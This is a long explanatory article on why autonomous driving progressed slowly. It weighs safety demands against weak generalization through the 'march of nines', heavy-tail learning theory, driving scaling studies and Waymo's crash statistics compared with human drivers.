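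Waymo's commercial cars therefore use two networks side by side. One derives from Gemini and interprets unusual scenes as a whole, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash. The other combines lidar and camera data to locate each object quickly and precisely, which matters when something appears from behind a parked car. A third network uses their outputs to choose the car's path. Waymo trains all three together, so Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, considers the system end-to-end. In his view, the term describes how a system is trained and can apply to any number of parts. The separate parts also make it easier to show that the system is safe, because engineers can check whether the second network found every object in a scene.

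Tesla and Wayve say that simplicity will win in the long run. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation in AI research that simple methods with more computing power tend to overtake designs that depend on human ingenuity. Understanding AI's writer suspects that the two companies and Waymo exaggerate their differences. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that may do a similar job to Waymo's object-locating network, and pitching a radically new approach helps to raise money. The companies' technical opinions also match their commercial positions, since Waymo has paid for lidar on every car and Tesla has sold millions of cars without it.

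### What should happen if the view is right

If models learn general driving skills, each new city should need fewer repairs than the last. Elluswamy claims this is happening and told investors that the time Tesla needs to launch in a new city will "trend towards zero", but he gave no figures for the effort involved. He said Tesla was spreading its small fleet across several cities partly to prove that the software is general. The number of cities is a poor measure of generalization because a company can choose easy districts and, as another Tesla executive pointed out on the same call, local rules also affect the pace of expansion. The number of repairs each city needed on streets of similar difficulty would be better evidence.

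If this view is right, driving skill should also transfer to new vehicles. Elluswamy says the models that drive Tesla's Model Y will also drive the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. But Musk said the Cybercab needs its own driving data before many of them can go on the road, so Tesla has been collecting it with Cybercabs temporarily fitted with steering wheels and pedals. This is consistent with the prediction if the software is only learning how the new chassis brakes and turns, since a person also needs a little time to get used to a different car. If the software had to relearn how to treat pedestrians, that would be evidence against the prediction. Wayve's business is a harder test, because its customers' cars differ from one another in more ways than two Teslas do.

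Finally, one improvement should fix whole families of failures. Tesla says that its new vision network improved the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold. That would mean 96 percent fewer of them, and if a thousand equally common faults had caused them, Tesla would have had to eliminate 960. No company could plausibly do that one by one in a single release, so such a result would be strong evidence that the failures shared structure. But a handful of common faults may have caused most interventions, and Tesla may have fixed those, in which case the improvement would not be evidence about rarer failures. An outsider would need the interventions sorted by cause to choose between these explanations, but Tesla has not even said what it counts as a critical intervention or what it measured the improvement against.

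## The view that slow progress reflects safety demands, not weak generalization

A different explanation for the long delay is based on the "march of nines" that Musk called the main constraint on Tesla's robotaxis. On this view, driving software learned to handle most situations years ago, and engineers have spent the time since making serious mistakes rare enough for public roads. That was slow because people tolerate very few failures from driverless cars, and because companies cannot let their cars fail on public streets to learn from the failures. The delay would then reflect how reliable the cars had to be, and would be poor evidence that they lacked some general skill.

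### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. By his account, "every single nine is the same amount of work," so the same effort produces a smaller improvement for the passenger each time.

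Waymo's volume of about 500,000 rides a week gives a sense of scale. The failure counts below are arithmetic and not Waymo's record.

| Trips without a serious error | One failure in | Failures at 500,000 rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 trips | 50,000 a week |
| 99% | 100 trips | 5,000 a week |
| 99.9% | 1,000 trips | 500 a week |
| 99.99% | 10,000 trips | 50 a week |
| 99.999% | 100,000 trips | 5 a week |
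| 99.9999% | 1 million trips | 1 every two weeks |

If every nine takes the same amount of work, a car that completes 90 percent of its trips safely is only a sixth of the way to the bottom row of the table. Even an ordinary driver's safety record is far down the table. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dolgov, told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in March 2026 that the half-million weekly rides added up to about 4 million miles, or 8 miles a ride. At Tesla's estimate of one major collision per 660,164 miles, the average American would have one in roughly every 82,000 8-mile trips, just short of the fifth nine.

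Karpathy was unsure of the number, but he thinks his team gained two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that pace, going from 90 to 99.9999 percent takes between eight and twelve and a half years. About that much time has passed since he rode around Palo Alto in an early version of Waymo's car, in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close, but software that fails on one trip in ten would usually give a perfect ride too.

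Karpathy's claim that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is one engineer's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with a long tail of rare faults. Suppose a hundred kinds of fault cause 90 percent of a car's failures, and a thousand rarer kinds cause nine-tenths of the rest. Engineers who fixed faults one by one would need ten times as much work for the second tenfold improvement as for the first. The work could stay constant only if each fix removed more kinds of fault as the faults got rarer. So if Karpathy is right, either the tail is thinner than in this example or the software already generalizes to some extent from one rare case to others.

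### Why cars cannot learn by failing

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced more realistic data for improving the software. The loop took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how far a company could scale up each round compared with the one before.

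Losing a game of chess does no harm, but Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button. Cruise, for example, lost its California driverless permits after a single crash.

The need to prove reliability also slows expansion. To be 95 percent confident that its cars fail on fewer than one trip in a million, a company needs about three million trips in a row without a failure. At 500,000 trips a week that takes six weeks, but at the 50,000 a week that Waymo provided in May 2024 it takes more than a year. The company cannot responsibly send out ten times as many cars to shorten the wait, because it has not yet shown that they are safe.

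Putting a safety driver in every car may not solve this problem. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), driving with nobody in the car "reveals novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over." For instance, if a safety driver slows down early for a confusing scene, nobody finds out what the software would have done. The post also calls upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since Tesla is attempting that upgrade, but the point about supervision holds regardless.

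Narayanan and Kapoor add that the companies that hurried did not succeed sooner. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and has closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this difference in success. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had the earliest start, but a safety failure clearly set Cruise back when it lost its permits.

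Companies may have chosen some of the delay. In a 2017 report cited by Semafor, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, estimated that releasing cars as soon as they were a little safer than human drivers, instead of waiting for perfect ones, could save hundreds of thousands more lives over three decades. If companies held back cars that already met that standard, caution alone explains the wait. But when Collison asked whether Waymo could have had a successful service in 2015, Dolgov said no, because later breakthroughs, mainly in AI, had been critical.

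Dolgov says that Waymo took about eight years to get from its first driverless operation to public riders in four cities, and then opened four more cities on a single day in early 2026. That timeline alone might not show whether Waymo was improving its system or only proving that a finished one was safe. But Dolgov gives much of the credit for the expansion to the company's fifth-generation system, which replaced many small models with a much greater reliance on AI and drew on data from all over the United States. The cars that served suburban Phoenix in 2020 were from the previous generation, and he describes their territory as fairly simple. So at least part of the eight years went into acquiring abilities that the earlier cars lacked.

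### Tasks that tolerate mistakes

If automated driving has progressed slowly because it must fail so rarely, tasks that tolerate more errors could be automated much sooner. Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence drew this conclusion when Patel asked him in 2025 why robots would not take as long as cars. No parent would let a teenager learn to drive alone, he said, but many would let a child try washing the dishes. Dishes can break, but a robot can usually correct a mistake at the sink and learn from it, so it can start with a small range of jobs and improve by doing them.

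Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that AI coding assistants are widely used despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They note that software which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

Tesla's supervised system is a mass product, while its unsupervised robotaxis are still a small fleet. Dolgov told Collison that a model like EMMA drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions and might be all that a driver-assistance product needs, but that it is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. Both kinds of product use the same roads, so the difference between them is good evidence that the tolerated error rate affects when a product can go on sale. It is much weaker evidence that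 the software has the necessary skills, because a supervising driver makes up for missing skills as well as occasional mistakes.

Karpathy thinks the need for a march of nines depends on how much harm a failure can do, not on whether the task is physical. He told Patel that professional software also requires one, since one bad line of code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, but that casual programming does not because little depends on the result. He accepts that adoption should still be quicker in software, which changes far faster than anything that touches the physical world.

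However, tolerance for errors lets a machine start work early only if it can already do the job most of the time. Brooks's cleaning robots fit the prediction, because a missed corner does little harm. A robot that tidies a whole house could also make many minor mistakes without much harm, but Brooks is still waiting for one that can cope with an ordinary home. Levine himself says that handling objects is in some ways a much harder problem than driving.

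Patel also raised an objection to the safety explanation. He said people argue that much of the time went into developing basic perception and enough common sense to respond to someone waving a car down, which newer models get from their general training. Karpathy was not convinced that newer models get so much this way. But if the objection is right about the past, the delay did reflect missing skills. Levine's account of 2009 supports the objection. He said engineers could then build a perception system good enough for an impressive demonstration, but they would "hit a brick wall when you try to generalize it."

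### Rare lapses or missing skills

Suppose a car fails on one trip in ten thousand. It might be able to handle every kind of situation but have a tiny chance of a random lapse on any trip. Or it might have a systematic gap in its skills. For example, it might drive perfectly except when it meets a fire hose lying across the street, which happens on one trip in ten thousand, and run over the hose every time. Its 99.99 percent success rate would then just be the share of trips without a hose. The safety explanation assumes mostly lapses, while Marcus and LeCun would expect gaps.

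Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling refund requests. An accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They therefore ran each task five times with each of 15 language models. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low, and models that could solve a task often failed on another run. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little.

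This supports the idea that reliability takes separate work after a system has acquired a skill, at least for language models doing office tasks. But the averaged score cannot distinguish random from systematic failures in a good driving system. At a success rate of 90 percent, an agent with purely random failures scores 0.64 and one with purely systematic failures scores 1. At 99.99 percent, the scores are 0.9996 and 1, a difference too small to detect in practice. An investigator would have to rerun the scenes in which the car failed. A car with random lapses would nearly always get through them, while a car that had never learned about hoses would fail again.

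*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this distinction into a single number. It splits a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, how much its answers scatter around that average. The number runs from 0, when all the model's errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent. The car with random lapses would score close to 1, and the car with the hose problem would score close to 0.

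No scene on a real road repeats exactly, so a retest has to vary details that should not matter, such as the angle of the sun or the color of the hose. A failure that goes away was closer to a lapse, while one that recurs with other hoses on other streets is a gap. Real fleets probably have both kinds of failure and some in between, as when a car stops for three hoses out of four.

Engineers need to know whether a failure is a lapse or a gap in training, because a backup works much better against lapses. Waymo's cars have a separate safety layer that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If such a checker misses one bad path in a hundred, and its misses are independent of the main software's mistakes, only a hundredth of the bad paths get through. But if the main software drives over hoses because its training never covered them, a checker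 with the same gap will approve the path.

Random lapses should be about as common in one city as in another, but failures caused by gaps could become more common when a service moves. A scene that turns up on one trip in ten thousand in Phoenix might turn up on one in fifty somewhere else. Dolgov told Collison that the core technology generalizes really well, but that Waymo could not use its San Francisco system in London without first collecting local data, adapting the system and validating it. Adapting to local signs fills a gap, but even a car with no gaps would need validation, so the time it takes to enter a new city is ambiguous evidence unless the company reports the two kinds of work separately.

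If most failures come from gaps in what the car has learned, the contrast between safety demands and weak generalization largely disappears. A strict standard delays a car only while the car fails to meet it. If the car fails because it has not learned to deal with certain scenes, it must learn to handle them, or to recognize that it can't, to reach the required reliability. The low tolerance for failure would still explain why those gaps kept cars off the road when similar gaps did not keep coding assistants off the market.

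Karpathy's own description suggests gaps rather than random lapses. He told Patel that a product has to face "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching", and a pocket is a cluster of similar failures. In May 2025, according to Semafor, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Random lapses would be unlikely to involve one type of object so often. But recalls are a biased sample, because a company or regulator usually needs several similar failures before it can name a defect. Isolated lapses would rarely lead to a recall, so there could be many that appear only in the companies' own logs.

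## How many kinds of rare situation there are, and how fast learning reaches them

If gaps in what a car has learned cause most of its failures, how fast it improves depends on how many gaps there are and how quickly a fleet finds them. Several researchers have tried to quantify this since 2018, and their results depend heavily on whether learning to handle one rare situation helps with another.

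### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two cases in which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, the surprises come in 100 equally likely kinds, so each kind turns up about once in 100 million miles. In the second, they come in 100,000 equally likely kinds, so each turns up about once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the first fleet has met every kind about ten times and, with luck, its engineers have fixed them all. The second fleet has met about 1 percent of its kinds, and after its engineers fix those, it still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

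No driverless fleet has driven a billion miles, and 300 million is more realistic given Waymo's total. If a kind of surprise occurs at random, m times on average, the chance that the fleet never meets it is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to both of Koopman's cases, assuming that engineers fix every kind the fleet meets.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
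| Average sightings of each kind in 300 million miles | 3 | 0.003 |
| Share of surprises that remain | e^(−3) = 5% | e^(−0.003) = 99.7% |
| Share removed | 95% | 0.3% |
| Miles per surprise afterwards | 20 million | 1.003 million |
| Miles needed to cut surprises tenfold | 230 million | 230 billion |

At the 50 million miles a quarter that El Español reports for Waymo, 230 billion miles would take more than a thousand years.

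Real streets probably contain a mixture of more and less common kinds of surprise. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 billion miles. In its first 300 million miles, the fleet cuts its surprises by nearly half. The next billion miles remove only about 3 percent of the original number, because surprises of the more common kinds are almost gone. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. Extrapolating from the first few years would lead people to expect the cars to be ready far too soon.

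The calculation assumes that each repair completely eliminates one kind of surprise and has no effect on any other. The first assumption is optimistic, since retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it targets. The second is pessimistic. If each repair also fixed 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 100, and the right-hand column of the table would match the left-hand one. The number of kinds therefore depends on the learner as well as on what appears on the road, since a mattress, a ladder and a dead deer count as one kind for a car that treats them alike.

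In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman accepts that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He objects to relying only on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

### Estimating what a fleet has not met

A log of past surprises contains a good deal of information about future ones, which can help a company judge which of Koopman's cases its own cars are closer to. Engineers cannot list every surprise in advance. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives the example of a light haze that makes the perception software fail.

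Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. They developed it while breaking German Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park, according to the encyclopedia article *Good–Turing frequency estimation*. The article uses the example of drawing colored balls from an urn. The estimated chance that the next ball will have a new color is the share of draws so far whose color came up exactly once.

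Suppose a fleet has logged 40 surprises: 14 flooded streets, 11 closed roads, 7 fire hoses, 2 loose horses and 6 oddities that each happened once. An estimated 6/40, or about 15 percent, of future surprises will be of a kind missing from the log. This is because an entry removed at random from the log has a 6/40 chance of being the only one of its kind, and the next surprise is in nearly the same position as the removed entry.

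In both of Koopman's cases, the estimate matches the figures in the table without using the number of kinds. After 300 million miles, each fleet has logged about 300 surprises. With 100 kinds, about 15 of these surprises will be the only one of their kind in the log, which gives 15/300, or 5 percent. With 100,000 kinds, about 299 will be, which gives 99.7 percent. A few hundred entries are enough to tell the two cases apart.

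Applying this to real fleets is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as one kind. If an analyst logs a flooded underpass and a flooded parking lot separately, the number of kinds seen only once rises, and so does the estimate of how often new kinds will appear. It would be sensible to count two surprises as one kind if a repair for one also fixes the other, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the past, so a fleet that moves to a new city has to start counting again. And it doesn't account for how dangerous the new kinds are.

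No published study seems to apply Good–Turing to a driving fleet, though engineers have asked how many kinds of situation remain unseen. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that testers can always find another type of scenario because the cars operate in the real world. The German reliability consultancy JHP (2025) reports that it adapted a method from reliability engineering to estimate the risk from unidentified scenarios within an operational design domain. Waymo and Tesla have the logs that a Good–Turing estimate needs. If they published the share of logged situations that occurred only once, they would reveal very little about their software, and outsiders would learn more about rare situations than they would from another total of miles driven.

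### Why rare events are hard to learn even after a car has met them

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the shape of the tail "not essential". They think the main difficulty is that dangerous events are rare. A network may fail to learn from these events even when they are in its training data, which would also be a problem for Koopman's fleet, which faces 100 kinds of rare situation.

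Liu and Feng's argument concerns gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. The training software takes a batch of examples, works out for each one the small change in the network's parameters that would reduce the error, and applies the average. Because a batch is only a sample, this average is a noisy estimate of the best change. Suppose that only rare events contain a useful correction and that routine examples just add noise. Liu and Feng compare an estimate from all the data with one that counts only the rare events. Both are right on average, but if rare events make up a share p of the data, the estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of the other. An earlier version of the paper (Liu and Feng, 2022) uses a rate of one in a million. At that rate the variance is at least a million times as large, so the typical error is at least a thousand times as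 large.

An event ten times rarer brings ten times the variance. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a thousand counts as 3 and one in a million as 6.

The result also rests on two conditions that seem hard to meet at the same time when a car learns from recorded driving. The corrections from routine examples have to cancel out on average, which is plausible only once the network has mastered routine driving. The corrections from rare events also have to be about as large as the routine ones, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Later, a network tends to make its biggest errors on rare events, so their corrections are larger than the routine ones and the penalty is smaller than 1/p. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, and the direction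 of their result seems right even if the size is uncertain.

Liu and Feng add that progress makes the problem worse, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations and so collects fewer examples. One remedy is to train mostly on rare events, but someone must first decide which recordings qualify. Crashes alone are not enough, since a network also needs near misses to learn how a crash can be avoided. Another remedy is to make dangerous events less frequent, for instance with sensors built into the road. They also suggest models that generalize and reason better, and mention that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. The curse of rarity therefore applies to models that can learn about danger only from examples of it, and Liu and Feng do not regard it as a permanent limit on learned systems.

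### Deriving the cost of a heavy tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, go further and estimate how fast errors should fall as the data grow. They work at Mobileye, which develops driving systems for carmakers. Their argument combines rarity with the fact that several driving actions are often equally correct. For example, a driver may pass a traffic island on either side, but a recording shows only the side the driver chose.

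They build these two features into an artificial learning task. In 90 percent of the examples, the input is of a common type that has two correct answers, and a coin toss decides which one the data contain. The other 10 percent consists of many rare types, each with one fixed answer. A small network trains on one example at a time for T steps, and each step changes its parameters slightly.

Take a rare type that appears with probability p. It turns up about pT times, and each time it pushes the parameters in the same direction, so the pushes add up:

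signal ≈ pT

The common type pushes the parameters as well, but in a direction that depends on the coin toss. Such pushes partly cancel, and after T of them the total displacement has grown only as fast as √T, as in a random walk. These pushes are also spread over d dimensions, where d is the number of values in each input. Only about 1/√d of each push falls along the one direction that matters for the rare type:

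noise ≈ √(T/d)

The network can learn the rare type once the signal is at least as large as the noise, that is, once pT ≥ √(T/d). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the number of examples it needs:

T ≥ 1/(d·p²)

A type that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many examples to learn. With d = 1,000, a type that makes up one example in a million takes about a billion examples, including about a thousand of that type. A type that makes up one in ten million takes about 100 billion, including about 10,000 of that type, so a few sightings would not be enough.

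The last step is to add up the rare types. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the r-th most common type is proportional to r^(−β). A β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. Suppose the network has learned every type down to rank r. Its remaining error ε is roughly the combined probability of all the rarer types, which is proportional to r^(−(β−1)). The type at rank r has a probability proportional to r^(−β), so in terms of the error, p is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into the formula for T gives

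T ≈ 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1)))

and solving for the error, with d fixed, gives

ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/2β)

The exponent is 1/4 for β = 2 and 1/10 for β = 1.25. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives an exponent twice as large, (β−1)/β, for Zipf-distributed data without the coin-toss noise, where one sighting of a type is enough to learn it.

| Tail | What the network needs | Error falls as | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it tenfold |
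|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | One sighting of each type | T^(−0.5) | 4 times | 100 times |
| β = 2 | Enough sightings to outweigh noise | T^(−0.25) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | One sighting of each type | T^(−0.2) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | Enough sightings to outweigh noise | T^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Learning the heavy tail takes a lot of data even without noise, and noise squares the amount needed. In a companion piece, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate that at an exponent of 0.1, reducing the loss (the error score that training minimizes) from one in a hundred to one in a million would take about 10^40 times as much data.

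### What the derivation takes for granted

In this artificial task, the answers for the rare types can be chosen independently at random, so learning one tells a learner of any size nothing about the others. It is as if a car that had learned to brake for a ladder had no better idea of what to do about a mattress. The derivation therefore shows how much data a company would need if rare driving situations had nothing in common, but it cannot establish whether that is the case, which is the point LeCun and Marcus dispute with Tesla and Wayve.

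Real driving probably lies somewhere between. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that on long-tailed data even a nearly optimal learner may have to memorize some rare, atypical examples. The paper counts an example as memorized if a model gets it right after training on it but probably would not have otherwise. Engineers could test this in driving by training a model twice, with and without the recordings of fire hoses. If the model trained without them still stops for hoses, it learned to do so from other data.

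The network in the derivation is also far simpler than any that drives a car. Unlike the networks of Tesla, Waymo and Nvidia, it has a single hidden layer and no pretraining. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without proof, that deeper networks would do worse because noise compounds from layer to layer. Their noise estimate may be too pessimistic even for the small network. In the solution they construct, the hidden units that handle rare types do not respond to the common type, so common examples do not change these units' weights. As training approached that solution, the noise would stop reaching those units.

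Nobody has established what β is for driving. The value of 1.25 is convenient because it yields an exponent of 0.1, close to the slow rate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute to language models. They compare β = 2 to natural language, but *Learning Curve Theory* puts the value for word frequencies near 1. At that value their exponent is close to zero, which would mean that language models hardly improve with more text. Language models do improve, so something besides the frequencies of rare items must also affect how fast a network learns them.

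Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it is promoting an alternative to collecting ever more data. Its tool, Meteor, looks for a pattern in a model's failures, describes it in words, finds or generates more examples, and trains the model on them. In one case, Meteor proposed that a model was missing pedestrians whose head or legs were hidden, then searched for examples such as people behind car hoods and people in draped clothing. This works only if one weakness explains failures in many different scenes, and the artificial task rules that out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail "enumerable" with the right tools, and they accept that pretrained networks and deliberate collection of rare events both strengthen the signal. That is much more hopeful than the figure of 10^40. But the companion piece does not report how far Meteor reduced any failure rate, so it is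 not evidence of how many situations one repair covers.

### What measured scaling laws cover

In a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with the road layout and the traffic lights, and predicted the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used in training, leveling off toward a constant. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and they needed more data. The researchers suspect this is partly because a model needs a lot of driving data to capture the less common kinds of driving.

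Baniodeh and colleagues also tested whether better prediction made for better driving, a link that earlier studies had often failed to find. They gave each model a route and let it drive through simulated 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often. This is good evidence that scale helps a planner, although they say their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for the failures.

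These results are consistent with Mobileye's. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would also expect a steady decline along a power law, but they disagree with the optimists about how steep it is in the tail. Baniodeh and colleagues did not measure the tail separately. Although they chose varied and interesting recordings, including construction zones and emergency vehicles, they report totals across all scenes and say that uneventful modes such as driving straight dominate the training data. At Koopman's illustrative rate of one surprise per million miles, 5.6 million miles would contain about six. The models also worked from lists of objects that the perception software had identified, so the study cannot show what happens when that software fails to recognize an overturned trailer.

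Averages hide rare failures almost by construction. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), a study of navigation in cities based on web videos, writes the average risk of a model as a sum over all kinds of situation:

R = Σ p(z)·r(z)

Here p(z) is how often situation z occurs and r(z) is the model's average error in it. If a situation occurs in one of every 100,000 scenes and the model gets it wrong every time, it adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average failure rate, so fixing it completely would not visibly change the average. The study therefore measures rarity and difficulty separately.

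Even ordinary performance can level off on one measure while still improving on another. JHP compared three versions of a perception model trained on progressively larger data sets. Between the second and third versions, precision (the share of reported objects that were really there) hardly improved, but recall (the share of real objects that the model reported) rose a great deal. Someone tracking only precision might have concluded that more data was pointless, although the model was still learning to detect objects it had missed.

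Baniodeh and colleagues did find transfer between road users. Some models trained only on the movements of other road users predicted the path of Waymo's own car reasonably well, and ten miles of data on other road users was as useful as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so both kinds of data covered the same streets through the same sensors. The traffic was also mostly everyday, so the result may not extend to rare situations.

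In a 2024 study that Baniodeh and colleagues summarize, Zheng and others trained an end-to-end model on 4 million recorded demonstrations from 23 types of scenario. Performance rose as a power law of the amount of data, and it rose considerably more when they increased the proportion of long-tail scenarios. The signal-to-noise formula also implies that a larger share helps, since doubling a rare type's share of the data cuts the amount required to a quarter. But a model can improve on rare scenes it sees more often without improving on those it has not seen.

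*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which reason in words before they steer, in simulated scenes with complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. Before any extra training on rare scenes, Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8 percent of the scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1 percent. Those are poor results for large pretrained models, but they are imprecise because the test set was probably tiny. The percentages match 10 collisions in 17 scenes and 11 in 18. The researchers also picked scenes of known difficulty, so the figures do not show how often such a model would crash on an ordinary trip.

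To test the disputed assumption, a scaling study could group scenes by how often each kind appears in the training data, leave some kinds out, and track the error on each group as the data grow. If rare situations are as unrelated as the ones in Mobileye's artificial task, the error on the omitted kinds will stay flat however much other driving data is added. If it falls, the rate of decline will show how much each additional mile of recorded driving helps in situations missing from the training data.

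## What the crash record shows

Scaling studies test models on recordings or in simulation. Outsiders can judge a driverless fleet on public roads by its crashes, which companies must report to the federal government. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that a fair comparison with human drivers requires a very large number of miles.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND study *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate a lower rate.

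Their simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. If each mile carries a probability F of a death, the fleet gets through n miles without one with probability (1 − F)^n. Even a fleet no safer than human drivers can have a lucky run, so it has to keep driving until luck becomes an implausible explanation. At the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, that means until the probability has dropped to 5 percent:

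(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This distance is a minimum, because a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45 percent chance of at least one death over the original distance.

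More precise claims need far more driving. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so estimating a death rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If driverless cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only a 50 percent chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5 percent safer, an 80 percent chance would take 215 billion miles.

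| What the fleet must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, and a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

Measuring a car's injury rate takes fewer miles than measuring its death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

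In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, a safety researcher objects that this reasoning treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The researcher prefers to ask how much crash-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a car is either as dangerous as a human driver or ten times safer. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 50 percent confident that the car was safer should become 73 percent confident, and one who was 90 percent confident should become 96 percent confident. As the researcher says, the final confidence still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

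### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, enough for firm conclusions about injuries. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who caused them, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. That 82 percent reduction was unchanged from March, when Waymo (2026) reported it at 170 million miles.

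The reductions vary by type of crash. These are the larger categories for crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
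| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted striking and struck cars separately. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also struck from behind 40 percent less often, but the sample was too small to rule out no difference.

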